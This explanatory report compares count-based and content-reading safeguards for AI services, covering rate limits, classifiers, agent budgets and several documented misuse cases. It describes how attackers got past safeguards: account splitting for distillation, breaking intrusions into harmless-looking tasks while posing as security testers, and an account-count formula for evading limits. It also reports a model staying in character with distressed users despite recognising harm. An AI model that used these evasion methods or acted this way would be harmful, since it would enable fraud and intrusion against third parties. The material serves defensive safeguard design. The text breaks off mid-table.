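# Content-blind and content-aware safeguards for AI systems

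## What safeguards can measure

An AI safeguard is a measure a company or government takes to stop an AI system from causing harm or to make it harder to misuse. Some safeguards limit a quantity, such as how many requests a customer can send in a minute, how long a teenager can talk to a chatbot in a day, or how much computation can go into training a model before extra rules apply. Others examine what people ask and what the model answers. The choice between the two affects how many harmless users a safeguard stops, how much private conversation a company has to look through, and how easily a determined person can get around the safeguard.

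If a user sends a chat service 300 messages between midnight and four in the morning, the service can count them, but it can't tell from the count alone whether the user is a novelist drafting dialogue, a person in crisis who can't stop talking to the chatbot, or a script harvesting answers. The three look quite different if software reads the messages, but reading is more intrusive and introduces other errors. For example, the software may mistake a novelist's dialogue about suicide for a real crisis. The service can also combine the two methods by counting everyone's messages and reading only the conversations that run past 200.

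A safeguard is content-blind if a quantity such as time, volume, rate or compute triggers it, without any interpretation of what people say or make. It is content-aware if its trigger depends on an interpretation of the prompts (what the user sends), the outputs (what the model sends back), or the model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while turning a prompt into an output). A service that stores every conversation in full but only counts the messages has a content-blind safeguard, because only the count can trigger it.

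### Four examples

A rate limit caps the requests, tokens or spending of one account or key in a given period. Tokens are the word-sized pieces of text that a language model processes, and a key is the credential that a customer's software presents. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, which lists the limits for its Claude models, gives two purposes for them: mitigating misuse and managing capacity. A limit that works for managing capacity may not be the right one for mitigating misuse.

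A session cap limits how long, or for how many turns, a conversation may continue. A break reminder is a weaker measure that interrupts the conversation without ending it. In late 2025, Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, used a measure similar to a session cap, a daily time limit for users under 18 that started at two hours, according to Fortune (2025). The limit was temporary, and from November 25 the company ended open-ended chat for that age group, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

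Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk.

A classifier is a model that scores content for harmfulness, and the safeguard acts when the score passes a threshold. In its developer guidance, Google distinguishes input classifiers, which check what goes into the main model, from output classifiers, which check what comes out.

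| Safeguard | What it observes | What it infers | What happens when it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests, tokens or spending per account | Automated abuse, bulk copying or overload | The service rejects further requests until the allowance refills |
| Compute threshold | Operations spent on training | A model capable enough to do widespread harm | The developer comes under stricter rules; the model can still go on sale |
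| Session cap | Minutes or turns | Overuse or dependence | The conversation ends; with a break reminder, it only pauses |
| Classifier | Prompts, outputs or activations | Harmful content | The service blocks the exchange or passes it to a reviewer |

### An older pair of terms

The distinction predates the current chatbots. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) drew a similar one as part of a survey of how messaging apps, social networks and other online services fight abuse. She calls a technique content dependent if it requires the provider to have the technical ability to access users' files and communications at will, and content oblivious if the provider cannot, or does not, access the content on its own. Automated scanning and human review are content dependent, while user reports, metadata, and numerical limits on forwarding or group size are content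 oblivious.

Pfefferkorn counts user reports as content oblivious, even though a moderator ends up reading the reported message. Her reason is that the provider learns of the message from someone else, not through its own access. This makes sense for her purpose, since much of her argument concerns what a provider can still do under end-to-end encryption, when it can't read the messages that pass through its system. User reports still work in that case, but scanning on the provider's servers doesn't.

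A hosted AI model normally has to receive a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the provider could nearly always read the prompt too. A definition based on whether the provider can access content therefore does little to distinguish one safeguard from another. If safeguards are instead classified by what triggers them, a user report is content-aware, because someone interpreted the content and that interpretation triggered the safeguard. Under both definitions, message caps are content-blind and classifiers are content-aware.

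Hash matching is hard to classify under either definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and providers compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn leaves its status open, since one can regard the fingerprint as information about the file. It seems reasonable to call the technique content-aware because a person interpreted the original picture when it went on the list of known images, even though the comparison itself involves no interpretation.

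### Between counting and reading

Metadata is information about a message, account or user, such as timing, address or payment method, other than the message's content. For AI services, it fits best in the middle of a spectrum, after bare quantities and before patterns of behaviour and content. Real systems fall at many points on this spectrum, and quite a few use several kinds of information at once.

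A fixed cap that applies to everyone depends only on quantity. A count also triggers Anthropic's rate limits, but the threshold can depend on the account's history. The company may start organisations with little usage history on lower limits and raise them as the history builds up.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses to estimate whether a user is under 18, including the account's age, the times of day when the user is usually active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. None of these requires reading a conversation. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a person talks about, which software can identify only by processing the conversation.

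A content-blind limit can also depend on a content-aware guess about who the user is. Character.AI's two-hour limit measured only time, but the company applied it to users it judged to be under 18 based on the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

China's rules for AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, may or may not have the same structure, because lawyers and commentators read them differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats the reminder after every two consecutive hours as required only where a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. On that reading, a provider must judge a user's behaviour before timing their use. Just Security describes a break reminder required after two hours of continuous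 use, regardless of age, which needs only a timer. A provider would have to build quite different software for each reading.

Patterns across many accounts can reveal misuse that no single message does. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a routine technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), however, accuses three Chinese labs of distilling Claude in breach of the company's terms, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless on its own. The campaign became visible when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. One lab's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic relied on content too, such as the narrow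 focus of the prompts, but it traced the campaigns to particular labs largely through IP addresses and request metadata.

The divisions along the spectrum are not stable. Pfefferkorn warns that the same data can be content in one context and metadata in another. A picture, for example, is content in the body of a message but metadata when it serves as a user's avatar. *It's Too Complicated* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2016), which she cites, shows that the problem predates the internet. The digits a telephone caller dialled were once used only to route the call. Then customers of cheaper long-distance companies started dialling a local number first, followed by an account code and the number they actually wanted. To the local telephone company, those later digits were the content of a call.

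Bellovin and colleagues add that people can increasingly derive the meaning of a communication from metadata that looks innocuous. On a companion app, for example, the choice of character is technically a setting, much like a dialled number, but a user who opens a chat with a virtual boyfriend has already disclosed a good deal. An assurance that a safeguard "only uses metadata" therefore means little until the operator says which fields it uses.

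### Where safeguards act

Anthropic says its safeguards team works across several layers, from influencing how a model learns to enforcing policies in real time. Five points of action are useful for comparing safeguards: training, account, session, request and output. Both content-blind and content-aware safeguards can operate at each point.

Compute thresholds are appealing largely because there are no users or conversations to examine during training. The AI Act also provides for the content-aware alternative, which is to test the model with benchmarks and other technical tools and judge its answers. At the account level, a company can cap monthly spending or estimate the user's age. A session cap limits a single conversation, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect a slow escalation that isn't visible in single messages. Companies can apply rate limits and input classifiers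 to individual requests. They can check outputs with classifiers and also limit their quantity, as Anthropic does by capping output tokens per minute.

Safeguards that act later have more specific evidence. An output classifier checks the answer that might do harm just before the user gets it, whereas a compute threshold applies when the harm is still a guess about what unknown people might do with the model.

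### Signals that stand in for harm

Every content-blind safeguard uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for harm. Sending three hundred messages in a night, for example, is not harmful in itself. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and capability is itself only a step towards harm. The quantity can also be uncertain. A service knows exactly how many requests it received, but an outsider has to estimate a developer's training compute. The European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to do this, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters.

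A classifier's score is a proxy too. It estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category that people have labelled harmful, but a text in that category may never lead to an injury. A nurse and a person in crisis can ask an identical question about a lethal dose, and a classifier given only the question will give both the same score. Content is also not always a better indicator of harm than volume. Anthropic's data-analyst prompt would pass most content checks, and the volume of requests revealed the campaign.

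Safeguards make mistakes, and people find ways around them, because the signal a safeguard measures doesn't always match the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, the chat service might lock users out after 200 messages a night in the hope of protecting people in crisis.

- A false positive is a harmless case that the safeguard flags or stops, such as the novelist at message 200.
- A false negative is a harmful case that it misses, such as a person in crisis who sends only 40 messages.
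- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly flags or stops. If 9,900 users are fine and the cap locks out 495 of them, the rate is 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful. If 100 users out of 10,000 are in crisis, it is 1%.
- Evasion is doing the harmful thing while avoiding the safeguard's trigger, as when someone who is harvesting answers spreads 300 messages over ten accounts.
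- Gaming is arranging one's conduct to fall on the favourable side of a known rule, often lawfully, while keeping what the rule was meant to catch. A developer games a compute threshold by ending a training run just short of 10²⁵ operations and releasing a model about as capable as one just over the line.

A false positive rate of 5% means that a safeguard locks out 5% of harmless users. When harm is rare, the share of lockouts that are mistakes is far higher than 5%. Operators can choose which error to favour. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the under-18 experience, which misses fewer teenagers but makes more adults prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

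Evasion and gaming both avoid triggering the safeguard. Roughly, evasion stops working once the operator fully understands it, while gaming still works. The 24,000 accounts were a case of evasion, because they were useful only while Anthropic had not connected them. Spreading activity over many accounts so that none exceeds a limit is called account splitting, or a Sybil attack among security researchers. Evasion of a classifier usually takes the form of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Companies look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, in which they pay or invite people to try to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it.

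The developer just under the compute threshold does not need to hide how much compute it used. But gaming a rule requires knowing it, and limits on quantity are especially exposed because honest customers need to know them to plan. Anthropic publishes its standard limits for each model, and its responses to a customer's software include the number of requests remaining. A company can more easily keep a classifier's threshold secret.

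Better detection helps against evasion but not against gaming, where the operator already has all the facts and the fault lies in the rule. The AI Act provides for this case by letting the European Commission place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold.

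## Choosing a signal that fits the harm

Before anyone sets a limit or trains a classifier, they have to decide what the safeguard should measure. That depends mostly on the harm, and three questions narrow the choice a good deal:

1. Does the harm grow with quantity, or does one answer suffice?
2. Does quantity separate harmful use from ordinary use?
3. Is the harm visible inside a single exchange, meaning one prompt and the reply to it?

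If a single answer is enough to cause harm, a limit on quantity can't help much, since a cap of 100 answers a day still lets 100 through. If the harm takes thousands of requests, a cap might work, but only if ordinary customers send far fewer. Many harms require a large number of requests, but the number alone doesn't distinguish them from ordinary use.

How much a content-aware safeguard has to read depends on whether a single exchange can reveal the harm. If it can, software can check each exchange and then discard it, which takes few resources and is fairly unintrusive. If the harm only shows up over a whole conversation or across several accounts, the operator has to store and compare much more data. Sometimes the evidence isn't in the conversations at all.

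### Copying, weapons and dependence

Copying a model's abilities through distillation takes a large number of answers, because a single answer has almost no value as training data. In the campaigns against Claude, individual prompts could look harmless, but the total across linked accounts was far above an ordinary customer's usage and revealed the copying. Volume and metadata are therefore the natural signals to start with when detecting distillation.

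A request for instructions for making a known biological weapon, by contrast, can be detected only from its content. One good answer could be enough, and the person asking may send fewer messages that day than a student revising for an exam. Sometimes the content is enough to identify a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company shut down, describes a user who wanted help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus better at spreading and at evading immunity. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the request in May 2026 based on the text alone. The company then investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

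In another case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and software for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments, but the atlas also covered compounds that act on paralytic targets. The classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It withheld the institutions' names and many technical details, so outsiders can't judge how close any of these projects came to a weapon. Still, the two cases show that the answer to the question about visibility can differ within one field.

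Time spent in the app is a poor way to tell who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Dependence builds up with use, but a novelist at work may spend just as long there. A single exchange isn't enough to tell either, since a user who says "I love you" to a companion character may be playing. Dependence harms the rest of the person's life, and even a full conversation history shows only part of that. A timer is therefore more useful for prompting a break or a closer look than for deciding who has a problem.

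### What other online services rely on

Messaging apps and social networks have been choosing between signals for much longer than AI companies have. Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn surveyed such services about 12 types of abuse. She sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and analysed the answers of 13 respondents from 11 companies and organisations. The services ranged from WhatsApp, with about 2 billion monthly users, to Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000.

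Nine of the 13 respondents said their services used metadata against abuse, and all nine looked at how often or how much an account acted. All nine used metadata to detect spam and bots, eight to detect phishing or malware, and only one to detect self-harm. This makes sense because spammers need volume to make money, while people thinking about self-harm don't act at any particular rate.

Pfefferkorn then asked all 13 which of three techniques their service found most useful for each type of abuse. User reports came first for nine of the 12 types. Automated content scanning led clearly for child sexual abuse imagery and tied with user reports for child sexual exploitation, such as grooming. Spam was a three-way tie. The votes for five of the types show the spread. The remaining respondents didn't know, declined to answer or said the question didn't apply.

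| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are very small. User reports lead for bots only because all three small sites chose them; among the large services, metadata led three to one. Pfefferkorn found most of her respondents through her own and her supervisor's contacts, and the sample leans towards large American companies. The answers are self-reported, and she never defined "most useful". She meant a technique that finds a lot of abuse with few false positives, but some respondents may have been thinking of cost or speed. She warns against generalising to all online services. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and automated classifiers have improved a great deal since.

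The result for child abuse imagery is probably the most robust, because the gap is wide and has an obvious explanation. A single picture is harmful in itself, and software can match it against a list of known pictures. Terrorist material is harder to scan for because the same clip can be propaganda in one post and news coverage in another. Pfefferkorn treats this explanation as speculation, since she didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

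User reports, the method these services valued most, work poorly in a private chat with a model. On a messaging app, harassment has a recipient who can report it. In a chat with a model, the only person present is often the one misusing it, and they have no reason to report themselves. Pfefferkorn notes a similar gap with child abuse imagery, which some recipients want and so have no interest in reporting. A dependent user is the person harmed, but may not want anyone to interfere. The victims of a scam or a break-in are outside the service and usually don't know which model was involved, if any.

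Tips from outside can fill a little of this gap. Ten of Pfefferkorn's 13 respondents accepted reports from outside the service. In 2026, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. But an AI company will only hear from people who already know that something is wrong and that its model might be responsible.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

An automated intrusion, in which an AI model does most of the work of breaking into a computer network, is harder to match to a signal than the other harms. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government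 agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it.

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that worked roughly as follows. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether a stolen password worked or extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. At a few points, Claude reported back to a human, who decided whether to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the human spent two to ten minutes.

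Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could sustain. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure the next day.

There is no evidence that a rate limit caught this attack, though it looks like an ideal case for one. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which points to how long the activity went on. Its report cites the request rate elsewhere, as proof that the attackers were running Claude autonomously. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath in December 2025, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed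 offensive activity, when one of several automated systems triggered a human investigation. He gave cyberattack classifiers and YARA rules, which look for known patterns in files or text, as examples of these systems, but didn't say which system triggered the investigation. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* says more specifically that monitoring flagged signs of automated task-chaining, but gives no source.

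A rate limit probably would not have done much good, because request volume is much less useful for telling attackers from customers than for telling machines from people. Several requests per second is strong evidence of automation, but coding agents are meant to automate work, and a legitimate developer may also run several instances at once. According to Graham, many of the attackers' tools were the same open-source ones that defenders use. The individual tasks looked harmless too, so the remaining option is to look for patterns across tasks and sessions. After the attack, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and started developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate large distributed ones.

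Looking for long-running patterns takes time, and a break-in can succeed in much less than two weeks. Anthropic reported that in a 2026 case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In the same set of cases, an attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Any limit attached to that key would have counted the attack against its rightful owner.

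Outside experts criticised the 2025 report. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check their own systems, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the people behind such warnings wanted "regulatory capture". Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs and asked why the model complied so readily with these attackers when other users get refusals and nonsense, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

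Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the 90% figure was hard to accept and that the operation looked more like a hybrid, with humans supervising the critical decisions. Anthropic also says humans were involved at those points, and acknowledges that Claude sometimes invented credentials that didn't work. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, cites the same reference for every technique it lists, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account.

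Most of this criticism concerns how autonomous the attack was, but how the attackers hid it matters more for choosing a signal. The sceptics are more accepting of that part of the account. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story was probably overstated, but said that details such as the splitting of tasks rang true. Anthropic is the only source for the request rate and the detection trigger, though its 2026 report lists indicators of compromise for many cases. The report also says that attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals use the same operating model. This supports Murray's prediction, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that such attacks would persist whatever the details of this one.

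### The dating-app network of 2026

In the espionage campaign, each task was part of something illegal. The case Anthropic calls GTG-15001 is harder, because the conversations might have been acceptable on another app.

A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play many of the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The apps mostly targeted users in the United States, and Claude was behind about three-quarters of the profiles in their feeds. The rest belonged to real gig workers, who took live video calls and followed users back on social media to make the app seem genuine. Another company's model suggested replies that the workers could tap. Users had a quota for matching and messaging, which they could refill by spending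 in-app coins.

The studio's system prompt, the standing instructions an app gives a model, read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion service. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The false advertising and the coins made the service a fraud, but neither was visible from inside any exchange.

The text contained some hints. The studio told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. A provider could flag such instructions, but it would probably also flag role-play services whose customers know they are talking to software. In a few of the sampled cases, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. Monitoring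 the model's reasoning might therefore have produced a few leads.

Counting messages per user wouldn't have helped much. The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, an average of no more than 94 per person, or about seven a day, which is not unusual on a dating app. The total was large, but the studio spread it over many throwaway organisations and bought access through resellers.

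Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the network. It says the vast majority of the accounts were affiliated with Chinese proxy networks, which relay traffic to hide where it comes from, and that its general detection of account abuse often disrupts such accounts. That kind of check can remove a fraudulent dating service without anyone realising the service is fraudulent. The direct evidence of deception came from other material, such as developer documentation describing an interface that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing the app. Anthropic passed details to both companies, which could see the storefronts and the payments.

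### Applying the questions to a new harm

The Kenyan tweets are a useful test because they fit none of the cases so far. A single fake tweet achieves nothing, so the harm grows with quantity. But the operator asked for batches of 50, which is normal for a marketing agency, and used the same method to promote retail brands, so quantity doesn't separate the two uses. A classifier reading one prompt at a time has a fair chance of catching the political use, because the operator explicitly asked for political posts that would look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign.

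However, it has a fair chance of working only while the operator is careless, so it is best to answer the questions assuming the operator is trying to avoid detection. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance malware, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently once the group had broken the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks. A harm that is visible in one exchange today may need the approach in the bottom row of the table once the people behind it adapt.

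| Does the harm need quantity? | Does quantity separate it from ordinary use? | Is it visible in one exchange? | Signal to start with | Likely to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | Yes | Content of each prompt and output | Requests with a plausible innocent purpose | Instructions for a known weapon |
| No | Not relevant | No | Who the user is, checked before access | Users with real credentials and bad aims | Toxin research with medical and military uses |
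| Yes | Yes | Either | Volume, added up across linked accounts | Activity on accounts that nobody has linked | Copying a model's abilities |
| Yes | No | Yes | Content of each prompt, with a count of repeat offences | Operators who leave their purpose out of the prompt | Fake grassroots tweets |
| Yes | No | No | Patterns across conversations and accounts, with time or metadata deciding which to examine | Harm that is over before a pattern forms | Automated intrusion, the dating apps, emotional dependence |

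## Setting rate and volume limits

A provider that limits volume has to decide which accounts' requests to add together, as well as the maximum number to allow, which tends to get most of the attention. The grouping mattered more in the distillation campaigns of 2026, because the companies behind them had spread millions of requests over thousands of accounts.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, a standard algorithm that allows short bursts of use but caps the average rate over time. The "tokens" in the name are permissions to send a request, not the tokens a language model reads.

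Suppose each customer has a bucket that holds 20 credits and refills at one credit per second.

1. The bucket starts full.
2. Each request uses one credit. If no credits are left, the service rejects the request.
3. One credit arrives every second until the bucket holds 20 again. While it is full, no more arrive.

| Time | The customer sends | Accepted | Rejected | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
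| 0 s | 30 requests at once | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 1–10 s | 1 per second | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 s | 2 per second | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 21–35 s | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 36 s | 20 requests at once | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The service accepted 56 requests in 36 seconds, using the 20 credits in the bucket at the start and the 36 added during that time. With a bucket of size B and a refill rate of r per second, at most B + r×t requests can get through in t seconds. Over a full day, this customer could send 86,420 requests, only 20 of which depend on the bucket's size. An operator should therefore focus on B to prevent sudden overload and on r to limit bulk copying.

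A simpler method is to allow 60 requests a minute and reset the count at the start of each minute. But then a customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, or 120 in two seconds. The bucket above has the same long-run rate but lets through at most 22 requests in two seconds. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, which amounts to a very small bucket.

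### What to count

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but the count is not very informative because requests vary so much in size. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work. The medians per model call were about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 875 new tokens and 214 output tokens. A one-line question to a chatbot also counts as one request, though it involves far fewer tokens.

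Counting tokens solves part of this problem. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output, and for most purposes its input limit ignores text that the model rereads from a cache, which takes little compute to process. At the median values in *TraceLab*, less than 1% of the input would count toward the limit. That is reasonable for managing capacity, but it makes the input limit a poor measure of how much material a customer is working with. Output tokens are a better unit for limiting distillation, since the copier wants the answers.

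Spending limits can be much tighter than request limits. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier, the lowest standard tier, may send Claude Opus 5.5 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day, but may spend no more than $500 a month. Zhu and colleagues put the average cost of a coding agent's call at about 11 cents. At that price, the organisation would reach its monthly cap after some 4,500 calls, which would take a little over a minute at full speed. Short prompts cost far less, but the spending cap would still stop someone determined to copy the model long before the request limit did. The next two tiers have caps of $1,000 and $200,000. A spending limit is a weaker deterrent to someone paying with stolen cards, though it still limits how much they can charge to each card.

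An operator can also cap the number of simultaneous sessions, which is useful against resale because a reseller has to serve many people at once. But a single developer may now run many sessions at once too. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes 857 Claude Code sessions from one power user over about four months. Only 59 were conversations with the person, while 567 were subagents that the main sessions had launched to work on parts of a task in parallel. A cap designed for chat users would have prevented much of this work.

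### Whose use to count together

If a limit applies to each API key, a customer who wants more usage can create another key. Applying the limit to something harder to replace makes this more difficult, but it can also put unrelated people under the same limit.

| The limit applies to | To get around it, someone needs | Who else it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Another key from the same account | A customer who runs several programs on one key |
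| Account | Another sign-up | People who share an account |
| Organisation | A new registration, and time to build up a usage history | Large companies with many teams |
| Payment method | Another card, possibly virtual or stolen | Departments that share a company card |
| Network address | A proxy service | Everyone in an office or university behind the same address |

Anthropic's limits apply to the whole organisation, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. Customers can set lower limits for individual workspaces, for example to stop one team from using up the whole allowance. The older Opus 4 models share one limit, so a customer can't multiply the allowance by switching between versions. But Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have separate limits, so a customer can still get more by using both.

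The provider also has to count traffic across every route to the model, because a limit on only one route misses whatever arrives through the others. In the February campaigns, proxy services spread their traffic over Anthropic's own interface and third-party cloud platforms.

### Budgets for agents

An AI agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step, a tool such as a file editor carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. A one-sentence request can lead to hundreds of calls to the model and its tools. An agent budget caps the steps, minutes or money that a task may use. The program running the loop checks the totals before each call, and stops or asks the person whether to continue once a total reaches its cap.

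The *TraceLab* data suggest roughly where to set a step cap for coding. The average task took 8.8 model calls and 4.3 minutes. About one task in ten needed more than 20 calls, and fewer than one in a hundred needed more than 100. A cap of 100 calls would therefore interrupt very little ordinary work, at least for developers like those in the study, who came from the research team's own circle.

A time cap is harder to set well. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but these calls made up 85% of all tool time. An agent that has run for an hour may have spent most of it waiting for a test to finish. Costs are even more uneven. The median session cost $0.61 and the mean was $9.70, while the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. A $10 cap would not affect most sessions, but it would cut off the long projects for which agents are especially useful.

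Anthropic's published limits include two that apply to agents:

- A company can set a spending limit on the workspace it uses for Claude Code. Requests over the limit can receive an error that states how long to wait before trying again.
- For Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, each organisation may send 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions or environments, and 1,200 to read from them.

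Neither limit restricts how many steps a single session can take or how long it can run. At 300 a minute, a customer could open 432,000 sessions a day, so the second limit protects the service from overload more than it restrains any one agent.

Subagents create a loophole if the budget applies to each session. A main session that starts ten subagents then has eleven budgets, which has the same effect as splitting the work across eleven accounts. The program should deduct what the subagents use from the budget of the task that started them.

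Companies mostly set agent budgets to protect themselves from a runaway program or an unexpected bill, so they have no reason to evade the limits. An attacker who writes the code that runs the agent can leave the budget out. A provider that wants to restrain attackers has to enforce its own limits on each account, and then deal with people who open more accounts.

### How many accounts an attacker needs

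Suppose someone wants Q answers within T days, and the provider allows each account L answers a day. One account can collect L×T answers, so N accounts can collect N×L×T. The number of accounts needed is therefore

N = Q/(L×T), rounded up.

An attacker who wants a million answers in 30 days needs 334 accounts if each is limited to 100 answers a day. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of accounts needed. A per-account limit therefore determines how much the attacker must spend, which is the number of accounts times the cost of each, but it doesn't cap how many answers they can collect.

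The formula assumes that every account stays open for the whole period. If the provider closes each account after d days, the attacker needs Q/(L×d) accounts. With closure after three days, collecting the same million answers takes 3,334 accounts instead of 334. The provider could get the same result by cutting the limit to 10 a day, but that would also affect every honest customer. Quick closure also helps keep attackers on the lower starting limits that Anthropic may give new organisations, since an account that is closed after three days has little time to earn a higher limit.

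Some copying is too small for rate and volume limits to matter. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. At a limit of 100 answers a day, one account could collect 5,000 in 50 days. The Hacker News reports a larger effort that sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its reasoning. Under the same daily limit, sending 100,000 prompts in a month would take 34 accounts.

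### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed campaigns of more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, but Anthropic didn't say how long they lasted, so the daily rate can't be calculated.

The September report describes a campaign by Alibaba that Anthropic calls the largest distillation attack it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 860 per account.

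Moonshot's traffic looked different. According to Anthropic, the company secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of about six per account per day.

Both averages assume that requests were spread evenly over the accounts, and the Moonshot figure also assumes that every account was active for all ten days. The second assumption doesn't matter much, because Moonshot's accounts averaged about 56 requests each in total, which would be the daily average even if every account had lasted only one day. An uneven spread could matter more, because a few busy accounts might have stood out.

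For comparison, the power user in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* made 54,170 calls in about four months, or roughly 450 a day. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 19,323 prompts and agent turns in 70 days of work on one software project. The *TraceLab* developers averaged about 35 calls a day, including days when they didn't use an agent.

The table lists these next to the campaigns, with three more sets of figures. Two are from the September report and cover Xiaomi and Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai. The third is from a June letter about Alibaba that is described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

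| Who | Calculation | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
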